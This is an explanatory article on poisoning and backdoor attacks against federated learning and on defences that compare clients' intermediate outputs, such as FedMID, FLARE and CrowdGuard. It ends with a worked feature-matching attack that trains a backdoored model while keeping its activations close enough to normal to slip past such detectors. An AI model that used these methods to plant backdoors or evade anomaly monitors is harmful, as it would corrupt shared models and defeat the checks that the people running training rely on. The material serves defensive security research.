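# Feature-matching attacks on federated learning defences, and how to test defences against them

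## Federated learning, poisoning and attackers who know the defence

Federated learning trains a shared model by combining updates from clients that keep their data to themselves. A central server coordinates the clients, which can be phones or whole organisations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) listed Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" recogniser among the products already using it, along with proposed uses in medicine, drug discovery and reinsurance. A phone application may draw on millions of devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each training round, while a consortium of hospitals or banks may have only a handful of members.

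The server never sees the data a client trains on, so a client can send back a deliberately corrupted model, which is called poisoning. Some defences try to detect this by running every client's model on the same inputs and comparing their internal activations. An attacker who knows about such a defence can train a malicious model whose activations look normal, so a defence is robust only if it also works against that attacker.

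### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the name and the algorithm that most later work starts from, FedAvg (federated averaging). At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the global model, which is a long list of parameters $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains its copy on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and ends up with slightly different parameters $w^k_{t+1}$. It returns these to the server, which averages them and gives more weight to clients with more data:

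$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

The result is the global model for the next round. Most of the security literature writes the same step in terms of the local update, the difference $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ between what the client trained and what it received:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

FedAvg averages the clients' neural networks, and it depends on those networks starting each round from the same parameters, which the server supplies. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random parameters, but when the two had started from the same parameters, the average did better than either classifier alone.

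The clients' data also differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples are drawn at random from one common pool. Federated data are normally non-IID because, for example, each phone holds one person's messages and photos. Experimenters imitate this by dividing a benchmark dataset unevenly among clients. *FedMID* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024), for instance, draws each client's share of each class from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter β, where a smaller β makes the shares more uneven. Non-IID data make honest updates differ more from one another, so a malicious update is harder to detect.

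### What one bad update does to an average

For example, five clients with equal amounts of data each send an update for a single parameter. Four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. If the fifth client were also honest and sent 1.0, the parameter would rise by the average, 1.0. If it sends −9 instead, the average is (4.0 − 9)/5 = −1.0, and the parameter moves just as far in the wrong direction.

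The attacker could have made the average equal any value $U$ by sending $5U - 4$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version: if the server combines the clients' vectors with any fixed non-zero weights, one malicious client can force the result to be any vector. The proof assumes the attacker can see what everyone else sent, but a cruder method works without that. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, made one of ten clients malicious. It couldn't see the others' updates, and it multiplied its own by ten to cancel the dilution from averaging. Within a few rounds the global model confidently labelled a chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker, while still doing well on the validation data.

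### Two aims and how to measure them

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the global model's overall accuracy. The natural way to measure its effect is to compare accuracy with and without the attack on clean test data.

A backdoor, or targeted, attack makes the model give a chosen output whenever an input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a small patch of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or something already in the scene. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. They found that under plain averaging, a single attacker selected for a single round could bring the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants were enough to reach 50%.

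The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. It needs to be reported with the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, because the attacker wants that accuracy to stay high to avoid suspicion, and a defence that lowers ASR by making the model inaccurate has achieved very little.

### Replacing the average

The server can replace averaging with a rule that tolerates outliers. The simplest is the coordinate-wise median, where the server takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed this rule. In the example, the values are −9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, so the median is 0.9. The attacker has lowered the result from 1.0 to 0.9, and no other value it could have sent would have lowered it further.

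Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole vectors. Suppose there are $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious. For each client's vector $V_i$ the server finds the $n - f - 2$ other vectors nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest}} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2 .$$

Krum then adopts the vector with the smallest total and discards the rest. With five clients and $f = 1$, it compares each value with its two nearest neighbours. The client that sent 0.9 has a total of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the client that sent −9 has a total of about 194, and Krum picks 0.9. This total is an example of an anomaly score, a number that a defence uses to rank clients by how far their models lie from the others.

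Both rules come with proofs. Krum's requires $2f + 2 < n$ and honest vectors that are independent draws from one distribution whose spread is small next to the true gradient. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that federated clients violate such assumptions. The toy example hints at the consequence, since the honest client that sent 1.3 gets a score of 0.25, the highest of the four, perhaps only because its owner's data are unusual. They also point out that many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update, so the server has no individual vectors to compare. Every defence that inspects clients one by one has this problem.

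The guarantees also bound the error only asymptotically and leave the constants open, as Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, so the error can still be large in practice. Their attack raised the error of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75. Variants of Krum are still used, including MultiKrum, an extension that practitioners often prefer for its better results. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

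### Looking inside the network

The median and Krum compare parameters, which are an indirect guide to what a model does. For example, one of the small networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. The 784 pixel values pass through two layers of 200 units each, and a final layer produces ten scores, one per digit. The network has 199,210 parameters.

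When the network receives a picture of a 7, its second layer produces a vector of 200 activations. This vector is an intermediate output, also called a feature. The final layer uses only this vector to score the digits, so the vector is how the network represents that image. It varies from image to image, while the network's parameters stay the same for every input.

Swapping two units in the second layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters. A rule based on distance would register the change, yet the ten scores stay the same for every possible image. Conversely, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) observe in *FLARE* that two models can be close together in parameter space and still have very different losses, which is what a careful attacker looks for. FLARE and FedMID therefore compare clients' models by their intermediate outputs on a common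 set of inputs, called probe inputs.

### Three levels of knowledge

How hard a defence is to beat depends on what the attacker knows. Han and colleagues test against three levels of attacker knowledge. At the first level, the attacker has no information about other clients and can only use attacks such as training on wrong labels. At the second, the attacker has statistics of the honest updates, such as their mean and standard deviation. At the third, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get round it, which makes the attack adaptive.

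Fang and colleagues treat knowledge of the server's rule and knowledge of the other clients' data as separate, and an attacker can easily have the first without the second.

The best-known attack at the second level is LIE, from Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*. Earlier attacks sent vectors far from the honest ones, and robust rules threw them out. LIE stays inside the honest spread. For each parameter the attacker estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, and all its clients then send

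$$\mu + z\,\sigma .$$

The attacker wants the largest $z$ that the defence will let pass. Suppose it controls 24 of 50 workers. It needs two honest workers to make a majority of 26, so it looks for a shift small enough that about two honest workers will lie beyond it by chance. Baruch and colleagues take the point on the normal curve with 48/50 = 96% of the values below it, which gives $z = 1.75$. (Only the 26 honest workers vary along that curve, and counting them alone gives 24/26 and a $z$ of about 1.4.) If honest updates to a parameter average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a $z$ of 1.75 means every malicious client sends 1.35. A single shift of this size is harmless, but shifting every parameter this way in every round does harm the model.

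Baruch and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Besides Krum, they tested the trimmed mean, which averages only the values nearest the median, and Bulyan, which uses Krum to select a group of vectors and then takes a trimmed mean of the group. In the untargeted runs, about 20% of the workers were malicious and $z$ was 1. In the backdoor runs, 24% were malicious, $z$ was 0.2, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of the image.

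| Aggregation rule | Share of accuracy lost (untargeted) | Accuracy on clean images (backdoor) | ASR (backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging, which includes no defence, did best in every column. It dilutes the malicious vectors among the honest ones, while Krum may select a malicious vector and adopt it whole. Averaging is still unsafe, since a single client sending −9 ruins it, and with a larger $z$ and more weight on the backdoor the attackers reached 100% ASR against it on MNIST. Because averaging can do better than a defence, the harm an attack causes under a defence is hard to interpret without running the same attack with no defence.

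Researchers disagree about whether to call LIE "omniscient". Han and colleagues do, because it uses statistics of honest updates. Baruch and colleagues call it "non-omniscient", because the attacker can estimate those statistics from the workers it controls if their data resemble everyone else's. The second description is closer to how the attack works, though that condition can fail when data are non-IID.

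LIE is also outdated. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested it against nine robust rules and defences, most of them newer than Krum, and found it ineffective in most cases. Their own attack, XFED, belongs at the first level because each malicious client works alone, sees only its own data and the successive global models, and knows nothing about the defence. With 20% of clients malicious, LIE reduced an MNIST classifier's accuracy by 2.5 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the server's rule, while XFED reduced it by 7 to 81 points. An attacker who knows less can therefore do more damage, so surviving one well-known second-level attack is weak evidence that a defence can withstand even first-level attacks.

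### Why claims are judged at the third level

Computer security has long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning and notes that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but the reverse doesn't follow. A defender may keep some limited information secret, such as particular random draws, as long as the attacker is assumed to know their distribution.

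Assuming that the attacker knows the defence is especially important in federated learning. Fang and colleagues note that a service provider may publish its aggregation rule to win its clients' trust, and any of those clients may be the attacker. Blanchard and colleagues made the same assumption in early theoretical work on robust aggregation, where malicious workers know the server's rule and every vector the other workers propose. Experiments have often used a weaker test, running a new defence against attacks designed for an older one.

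*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to rebuild the attack for the new version.

However, trying an adaptive attack does not guarantee a sound test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an already trained model. The designers of these defences had attempted adaptive evaluations, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and each attack had to be carefully tuned to its target.

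## Defences that compare models by their intermediate outputs

The median and Krum both assume that the distance between two clients' parameters reflects how differently their models behave. Swapping two hidden units breaks that assumption, and Han and colleagues show that any reordering of a layer's units does too.

### Why distance between parameters misleads

Han and colleagues take a network with one hidden layer,

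$$\hat y = \sigma(xW_1)\,W_2 ,$$

where $x$ is the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function applied to each hidden unit separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Each column of $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, so $W_1P$ is the same layer with its units in a new order. $P^{\top}W_2$ puts the outgoing weights in the matching order. Because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately and $PP^{\top}$ is the identity,

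$$\sigma(xW_1P)\,P^{\top}W_2 = \sigma(xW_1)\,PP^{\top}W_2 = \sigma(xW_1)\,W_2 .$$

Neural networks are permutation invariant, meaning that reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output for any input. A layer of 200 units has about $10^{375}$ orderings, so any network with such a layer has an enormous number of exact equivalents spread through parameter space.

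Models with similar parameters can behave differently. A first-layer unit in the MNIST network computes a weighted sum of 784 pixel values. Raising every weight by 0.01 moves the weights a Euclidean distance of $0.01 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.28$. On an image whose pixels all equal 1, this raises the unit's sum by 7.84. If the 784 changes had the same size but random signs, the distance would still be 0.28, but the sum would typically move by only about 0.28. A rule based on distance can't distinguish these two changes, and LIE works by making many small changes in a coordinated direction.

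Han and colleagues trained five copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, from the same starting weights on the same CIFAR-10 images, varying only the order of the images. The copies' parameters drifted further apart with every pass through the data, while the distances between their intermediate outputs hardly changed and sometimes shrank. In another run, two of ten clients trained on wrong labels, and Han and colleagues divided the distance among honest clients by the distance between honest and malicious ones. A low ratio means that the malicious clients stand out. The ratio was far lower for intermediate outputs than for parameters, and the ratio for parameters rose as local training went on.

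They offer permutation as a reason for the drift, but the experiment doesn't establish this. For that to happen, copies that start from the same weights would have to swap the roles of whole units within a few passes. Ordinary drift in directions that barely affect the output would produce the same curve. A plot by Wang and colleagues is also evidence against permutation. They fed the same images of cancer tissue to nine honest models and one with a backdoor, all trained from a common starting point. For each image, the nine honest feature vectors lay close together, which would be unlikely if units had swapped roles in the honest models. So permutation invariance is a good reason in principle to distrust parameter distances, but ordinary drift probably matters more in normal federated training.

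Differences in scale between layers also cause problems. Han and colleagues found that after 100 rounds with 20 clients and non-IID data, updates to the early blocks of ResNet-18 varied much more between clients than updates to the last blocks. If the server joins all layers into one vector, the early layers dominate the distance between clients and can hide an anomaly in other layers.

### FedMID: distances between noise inputs

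To compare intermediate outputs, the server needs probe inputs, but in federated learning it has no client data. In FedMID, a defence by Han and colleagues, the server draws $M$ synthetic images whose pixel values come from a standard normal distribution, then runs every client's model on all of them. These noise images reveal nothing about anyone's data, and the server doesn't need a suitable public dataset.

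Noise looks nothing like the training images, which matters most in the batch normalisation layers of ResNet-18 and many other image networks. These layers subtract a mean from their activations, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. After training, they normally use a mean and standard deviation stored from the training data. Noise produces activations with a different mean and spread, so the stored values would leave them off-centre and give every later layer unfamiliar inputs. The FedMID server therefore switches these layers to training mode, in which they use the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. The normalised activations then have mean 0 and variance 1, as they would for real images.

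This corrects the mean and the variance, but the probes are still noise, with no edges or objects in them. Networks without batch normalisation don't get this correction. In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2024) object to using any random inputs, arguing that a model's predictions on them aren't meaningful. FedMID only needs responses that differ between honest and malicious models, so the predictions don't have to be meaningful. Against a backdoor planted by relabelling triggered images, FedMID held the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 11.8%, compared with 50.9% under plain averaging. The result hardly changed when Han and colleagues varied $M$ from 100 to 1,000.

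The server doesn't compare two models' features directly. For each client $i$ and layer $l$ it first measures how far apart the model places each pair of probes:

$$S_i^{(l)}[k_1,k_2] = \lVert z_{k_1}^{(l)} - z_{k_2}^{(l)} \rVert_2 ,$$

where $z_k^{(l)}$ is the layer's output for probe $k$. The difference between clients $i$ and $j$ is the mean absolute difference between their matrices. Each pair of probes appears twice in a matrix and the diagonal is zero, so it is enough to add up the pairs once and double the result:

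$$\mathrm{Dist}^{(l)}(i,j) = \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{k_1<k_2} \bigl|\,S_i^{(l)}[k_1,k_2] - S_j^{(l)}[k_1,k_2]\,\bigr| .$$

Reordering a layer's units reorders the coordinates of all its outputs in the same way, so the distances between them stay the same.

This example uses a two-unit layer, three probes and three clients. Client B's model has the same features as client A's, but with the two units swapped and activations 10% larger. Client C is malicious.

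| Client | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Distance 1–2 | Distance 1–3 | Distance 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B (honest) | (0, 0) | (0, 3.3) | (4.4, 0) | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| C (malicious) | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Comparing the features themselves would go badly. Averaged over the three probes, A's features lie 3.5 from B's but only 1.3 from C's, and B would look like the outlier. The distance matrices give a different answer. With three probes, the formula gives:

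- A and B: $2(0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5)/9 = 0.27$
- A and C: $2(2 + 0 + 2)/9 = 0.89$
- B and C: $2(1.7 + 0.4 + 2.5)/9 = 1.02$

A client's anomaly score at a layer is the median of its distances to the other clients. With only two others, the median is the midpoint, which gives 0.58 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.96 for C. (The formula for the score in the FedMID paper would also count a client's zero distance to itself. The pseudocode leaves it out, and so does this example.)

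To put all layers on a common scale, the server then subtracts the lowest score at each layer and divides by the range, so the best client gets 0 and the worst gets 1. In the example, A gets 0, B gets 0.18 and C gets 1. The server averages these numbers over all layers and reverses the sign to obtain a normality score. The layers include the logits, the raw class scores at the end of the network, because an attacker who altered only the last layer would leave every earlier feature unchanged.

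To turn normality into weights, the server rescales the scores once more so that they run from 0 for the worst client to 1 for the best. For a rescaled score $\tilde N(i)$ it computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{clamp}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\ln\frac{\tilde N(i)}{1-\tilde N(i)} + 0.5\right),$$

where the clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. In effect, clients below about 0.38 get no weight, clients above about 0.62 get full weight, and those in between get a fraction. Two further rules override the formula. The best-scoring half of the clients, rounded up, always gets $a_i = 1$, and the worst client always gets 0. Finally the server divides each $a_i$ by the number of clients whose $a_i$ is above zero, and adds the weighted updates to the global model. In the example, A and B score 1 and 0.82, so each has $a_i = 1$ and a final weight of one half. C gets nothing. The size of a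 client's dataset plays no part, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming a large one.

FedMID excludes one client in every round, even if all of them are honest. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Without attackers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.0%, compared with 75.1% for plain averaging, and both figures fluctuated by more than two points over the last ten epochs. FedMID's extra computation made each round about 22% longer.

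Because the scaling depends on the highest and lowest scores in the round, one client with an extremely high score pushes everyone else's normalised score towards zero, which may let a milder attacker pass with full weight. Adding the same vector to every probe's features, or rotating them all together, also leaves the distance matrix unchanged.

### FLARE: comparing clouds of features

FLARE compares models' outputs at a single layer on real inputs. The server holds a small auxiliary dataset, which a trusted client could supply. In most of the experiments, this dataset contains ten clean examples of one class. Before the first round, the server trains the initial global model on these examples instead of starting from random weights. This speeds up training and makes honest clients' models more likely to produce similar outputs on the examples.

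The layer is the penultimate one, the last before the class scores. Wang and colleagues call its output a penultimate layer representation, or PLR. In the final layer each class $k$ has a vector of weights $\omega_k$, and its score is the dot product of $\omega_k$ with the PLR. The position of the PLR relative to these weight vectors therefore decides the prediction. Wang and colleagues also prove that if two PLRs $r_1$ and $r_2$ go through the same final layer, with weights $\Omega$, the resulting class probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ satisfy

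$$\lVert q_1 - q_2 \rVert_2 \le \lVert \Omega \rVert_2 \, \lVert r_1 - r_2 \rVert_2 .$$

Similar PLRs therefore lead to similar predictions, but distant PLRs can also lead to the same prediction, so an honest client with unusual data can look suspicious even when its model works well. The bound also covers only the inputs that the server tests, none of which contain the attacker's trigger. It further assumes that all clients have the same final layer. Wang and colleagues argue that clients' final layers stay similar because all clients start from the same weights and train briefly, but a malicious client can send any final layer. FLARE has no equivalent of FedMID's check on the logits.

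Running one model on $m$ auxiliary examples gives $m$ PLRs, which form a small cloud of points. The server compares two clouds $R_i$ and $R_j$ with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which estimates whether two samples come from the same distribution. It relies on a kernel $k(a,b)$, a measure of similarity between two points. FLARE's is Gaussian, so it equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The usual unbiased estimate is

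$$\mathrm{MMD}(R_i,R_j) = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{\substack{a,b\in R_i\\ a\ne b}} k(a,b) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{\substack{a,b\in R_j\\ a\ne b}} k(a,b) - \frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{a\in R_i}\sum_{b\in R_j} k(a,b) .$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each cloud, and the third, which is subtracted, is twice the average similarity between them. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each cloud and 0.78 between them, the MMD is $0.8 + 0.8 - 1.56 = 0.04$. If the clouds are far apart and the similarity between them is only 0.3, the MMD is 1.0. Wang and colleagues print $m(m-1)$ under the last sum too, which makes that term 11% larger when $m$ is 10. They chose MMD because it doesn't require estimating the parameters of a distribution, and ten points with 128 coordinates each are far too few for that.

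MMD ignores which probe image produced which feature vector. If a malicious model swapped the features of two probe images, its MMD to every other model would stay the same, but FedMID's matrix would usually change. MMD does compare coordinates across models, so shuffling a model's hidden units would generally change its MMD to the others but leave FedMID's matrix the same. FLARE therefore depends on honest clients keeping their hidden units aligned, as they appear to do when they start each round from the same model.

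The server could score each client by its average MMD to the others, but attackers who work together can exploit an average. Suppose that four of ten clients send the same malicious model. The MMD is 0 between two malicious clients, 0.3 between a malicious client and an honest one, and 0.2 between two honest clients, because their data differ. A malicious client's average is $(3 \times 0 + 6 \times 0.3)/9 = 0.20$ and an honest client's is $(5 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.3)/9 \approx 0.24$, so the attackers score as more normal than the honest clients.

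FLARE counts votes instead. Each client's model votes for the half of the models nearest to it, and a client's count $ct_i$ is the number of votes it receives. In the example, every honest model votes for the five other honest ones. Each malicious model votes for the three other malicious ones and gives its other two votes to honest models. A malicious client therefore receives three votes and an honest one at least five. FedMID's median protects against the same attack, since with these distances the median is 0.3 for a malicious client and 0.2 for an honest one. Both methods need a majority of honest clients.

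The server converts the counts into trust scores, which serve as weights in the average:

$$S_i = \frac{\exp(ct_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(ct_k/\tau)} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the weights favour the clients with the most votes. Wang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1. If the four malicious clients in the example spread their spare votes evenly over the honest ones, they together get about 2% of the total weight, compared with 40% under plain averaging.

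Wang and colleagues describe this as a soft decision, but with $\tau = 1$ it is nearly a hard one. Each additional vote multiplies a client's weight by 2.7, so a client with eight votes counts 148 times as much as one with three. An honest client whose data are unusual contributes almost nothing. This may explain why FLARE was less accurate than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 even without an attack (67.0% against 69.6%). They attribute FLARE's lower accuracy during attacks to the loss of useful knowledge in the malicious updates, but that can't explain the lower accuracy when there is no attack.

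In the main backdoor tests, with one malicious client in ten, FLARE brought the ASR to zero in all six combinations of attack and dataset. With plain averaging, the ASR ranged from 8.3% to 91.7%, so in the mildest case there was little for a defence to prevent. The 2025 journal version shows more of FLARE's limits. Wang and colleagues found it highly effective only while fewer than 30% of clients were malicious, although it was designed to require only an honest majority. With non-IID data, the ASR rose to 1.6% for one attack and 5% for the other. Those data were only mildly uneven, since every client still held at least eight of the ten classes. Because FLARE compares every pair of clients, detection time rose from 3.2 seconds with 10 clients to 28.3 seconds with 50.

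### CrowdGuard: clients test each other's models

FedMID uses artificial probes, and FLARE has only a few probes to work with. Clients have plenty of real data but can't share it, so in each round CrowdGuard's server sends all the local models to the clients. Each client examines the models on its own examples and votes on which ones to reject. Rieger and colleagues presented the system at NDSS, a security conference, in 2024.

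Sharing models between clients creates a privacy risk, because a client could study another's model to learn about the data it was trained on. CrowdGuard therefore runs the examination inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The server's code also runs in one, and each side checks the other's code remotely before sending anything. This makes CrowdGuard better suited to hospitals or companies with their own servers than to phones.

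Honest clients have few if any images with the attacker's trigger, and a backdoored model predicts normally on images without it. Rieger and colleagues assume that planting a backdoor still changes the outputs of some hidden units on clean inputs. They inspect every layer because an attacker could otherwise confine the changes to unchecked layers.

A validating client runs each local model $m$ and the global model on an example and measures the distance $d_m$ between their outputs at each layer. It does this with Euclidean distance and again with cosine distance, which depends only on direction. These distances don't separate the malicious models clearly enough, so the client divides each one by the distance $d_v$ for its own model, which it knows to be honest. It then exaggerates whatever departs from 1:

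$$\rho = \frac{d_m}{d_v}, \qquad h = \operatorname{sign}(\rho - 1)\,(\rho-1)^2 .$$

Suppose the client's own model is 0.20 from the global model at some layer. Another honest model at a distance of 0.22 has $\rho = 1.1$ and $h = 0.01$, while a malicious model at 0.40 has $\rho = 2$ and $h = 1$. The malicious model's $h$ is 100 times the other honest model's, although its distance is less than twice as large. The formula keeps the sign, so models unusually close to the global model also stand out, but less, because $h$ can't fall below −1, its value when a model's output is identical to the global model's.

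The client averages $h$ separately for each class, because examples of one class produce similar intermediate outputs. This gives each model one number per class and layer. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, reduces these to a single number per model. If most models are honest, the median of these numbers should belong to an honest one. If all are honest, the values above the median should be spread out much like those below it. The client checks this with three statistical tests, which compare the means, the variances and the overall distributions, each at a significance level of 0.01. It also runs two checks for individual outliers.

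If any test or check finds something, the client splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats this on the remaining models until the tests and checks find nothing. Repetition matters when attackers use several different backdoors, because the backdoored models may not all fall into one cluster. A separate rule stops the removal before it reaches half of the models.

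Malicious clients also vote, and although the protected environment guarantees that they run the right code, they can feed it false data. A simple majority vote would be fragile because, if 49% of the clients are malicious and all vote to accept a poisoned model, one honest client's mistake can get it accepted. The server therefore first sorts the clients' complete lists of votes into two clusters and discards the smaller one. It then adopts the most common list in the larger cluster and averages the models marked as accepted in that list.

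Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard classified every honest and malicious model correctly in nearly all their experiments, including one in which 49 of 100 clients were malicious and some in which an attacker adapted to the defence. The exception was the first round of training from a randomly initialised model, when CrowdGuard accepted every model. They point out that a backdoor planted that early has no effect. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average in the protected environment.

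### Fed-LSAE: similarity to the global model

*Fed-LSAE* (Tran, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) defends networks of connected devices that jointly train a cyberattack detector. It compresses the penultimate layer of each local model with an autoencoder, a network trained to pass its input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The values in the narrow layer form the local model's latent vector. *Fed-LSAE* then measures how similar each client's latent vector is to the global model's, uses the results to sort the clients into a benign and a malicious group, and averages only the benign clients' models.

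The measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, for two tables of features $X$ and $Y$ with one row per item and every column shifted to have mean zero, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on overall scale, rotation or the order of the columns. For clients A and B in the FedMID example it is exactly 1, because B's features are A's with the units exchanged and everything multiplied by 1.1. For A and C it is 0.53.

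The autoencoder is there for stability. *PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with Fed-LSAE, explains that an earlier defence, FedCC, applied CKA directly to the penultimate layer, whose representations are unstable when data are non-IID. Compressing the representations is meant to keep what separates malicious models from honest ones and discard the rest.

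Phan and colleagues also say that Fed-LSAE needs no auxiliary data, so it is unclear what inputs, if any, the models are run on. PenTiDef uses no probe inputs. Its algorithm takes the penultimate layer's parameters directly from the weights that the client submitted, then compresses and compares them. If Fed-LSAE works in the same way, it resembles FedMID and FLARE only in its terminology, and an attacker would have to imitate the weights of one layer instead of activations.

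PenTiDef divides the clients into two groups with k-means clustering and keeps the larger group. K-means will split almost any set of scores in two, so PenTiDef, like FedMID, usually discards at least one client even when all of them are honest. Phan and colleagues tested it on two intrusion-detection datasets against four untargeted attacks, with 8 of 20 clients malicious and IID data. PenTiDef scored 0.92 to 0.97, slightly better than FLARE's 0.88 to 0.96, and both were far above the 0.56 to 0.71 scored without a defence.

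The defences also differ in what they measure a client against. CrowdGuard and Fed-LSAE use the global model as the reference point, while FedMID and FLARE do not use it in the comparison.

| Defence | What it compares | Reference | Inputs | What happens to suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMID | Distances between probes, at every layer and the logits | The other clients' models | Gaussian noise | Reduced weight, and zero for the worst client |
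| FLARE | Clouds of penultimate-layer features, using MMD | The other clients' models | About ten clean examples held by the server | Very small weight |
| CrowdGuard | Euclidean and cosine distances between outputs, at every layer | The global model, scaled by the validating client's own model | Each validating client's own data | Removal by vote |
| Fed-LSAE | Compressed penultimate layer, using CKA | The global model | No auxiliary data (its successor PenTiDef reads the weights directly) | Removal of the group judged malicious |

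## The feature-matching penalty and its parts

A malicious client that simply trains on wrong labels tends to produce unusual intermediate outputs, which is how FedMID, FLARE and CrowdGuard detect it. But the client controls its own training, so if it knows that the server will compare intermediate outputs, it can measure them at every training step and keep them close to normal. Han and colleagues tested FedMID against such an attacker in the last of their three scenarios.

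### The objective

The attacker trains its model to minimise the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} .$$

The term $L_{\text{adv}}$ makes the model harmful. In the untargeted attack, it is the ordinary classification loss on the client's images after the attacker gives random labels to 80% or 100% of them. In the backdoor attack, the attacker stamps a 5 × 5 pattern in the bottom-right corner of 50% or 80% of the images and labels those images as the target class.

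$L_{\text{reg}}$ is the feature-matching penalty. The attacker draws $M$ noise images from the same distribution as the server's and computes

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \bigl\lVert z_{k}^{\text{global}} - z_{k}^{\text{mal}} \bigr\rVert_2 ,$$

where $z_k$ is the output of a chosen layer for the $k$-th image. The penalty is therefore the average distance between the features that the two models produce for the same image.

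The client keeps two copies of the global model it received and freezes one. At each step it computes $L_{\text{adv}}$ on a batch of its own data, runs the noise images through both copies to get $L_{\text{reg}}$, and updates the weights of the unfrozen copy to reduce the sum. The copies start out identical, so the penalty begins at zero and grows only as the harmful training changes the features.

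The attacker can't imitate the honest clients directly because it can't see what they send in the current round. Han and colleagues reason that the global model is representative of all clients, so a malicious model with similar features should pass for an honest client's. FedMID's score compares clients with one another, not with the global model, so this imitation works only to the extent that honest clients also stay close to the global model.

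### A linear example

Suppose a linear layer with two inputs and two units is the identity in the global model, so the input $(x_1, x_2)$ produces the output $(x_1, x_2)$. To make unit 1 also respond to input 2, the attacker adds a weight $a$ between them. The malicious output is $(x_1 + a x_2,\; x_2)$, which is a distance of $|a x_2|$ from the global output.

This distance is zero on the probe $(1, 0)$, however large $a$ is. On Gaussian probes, $|x_2|$ averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the penalty is about $0.80a$ for positive $a$.

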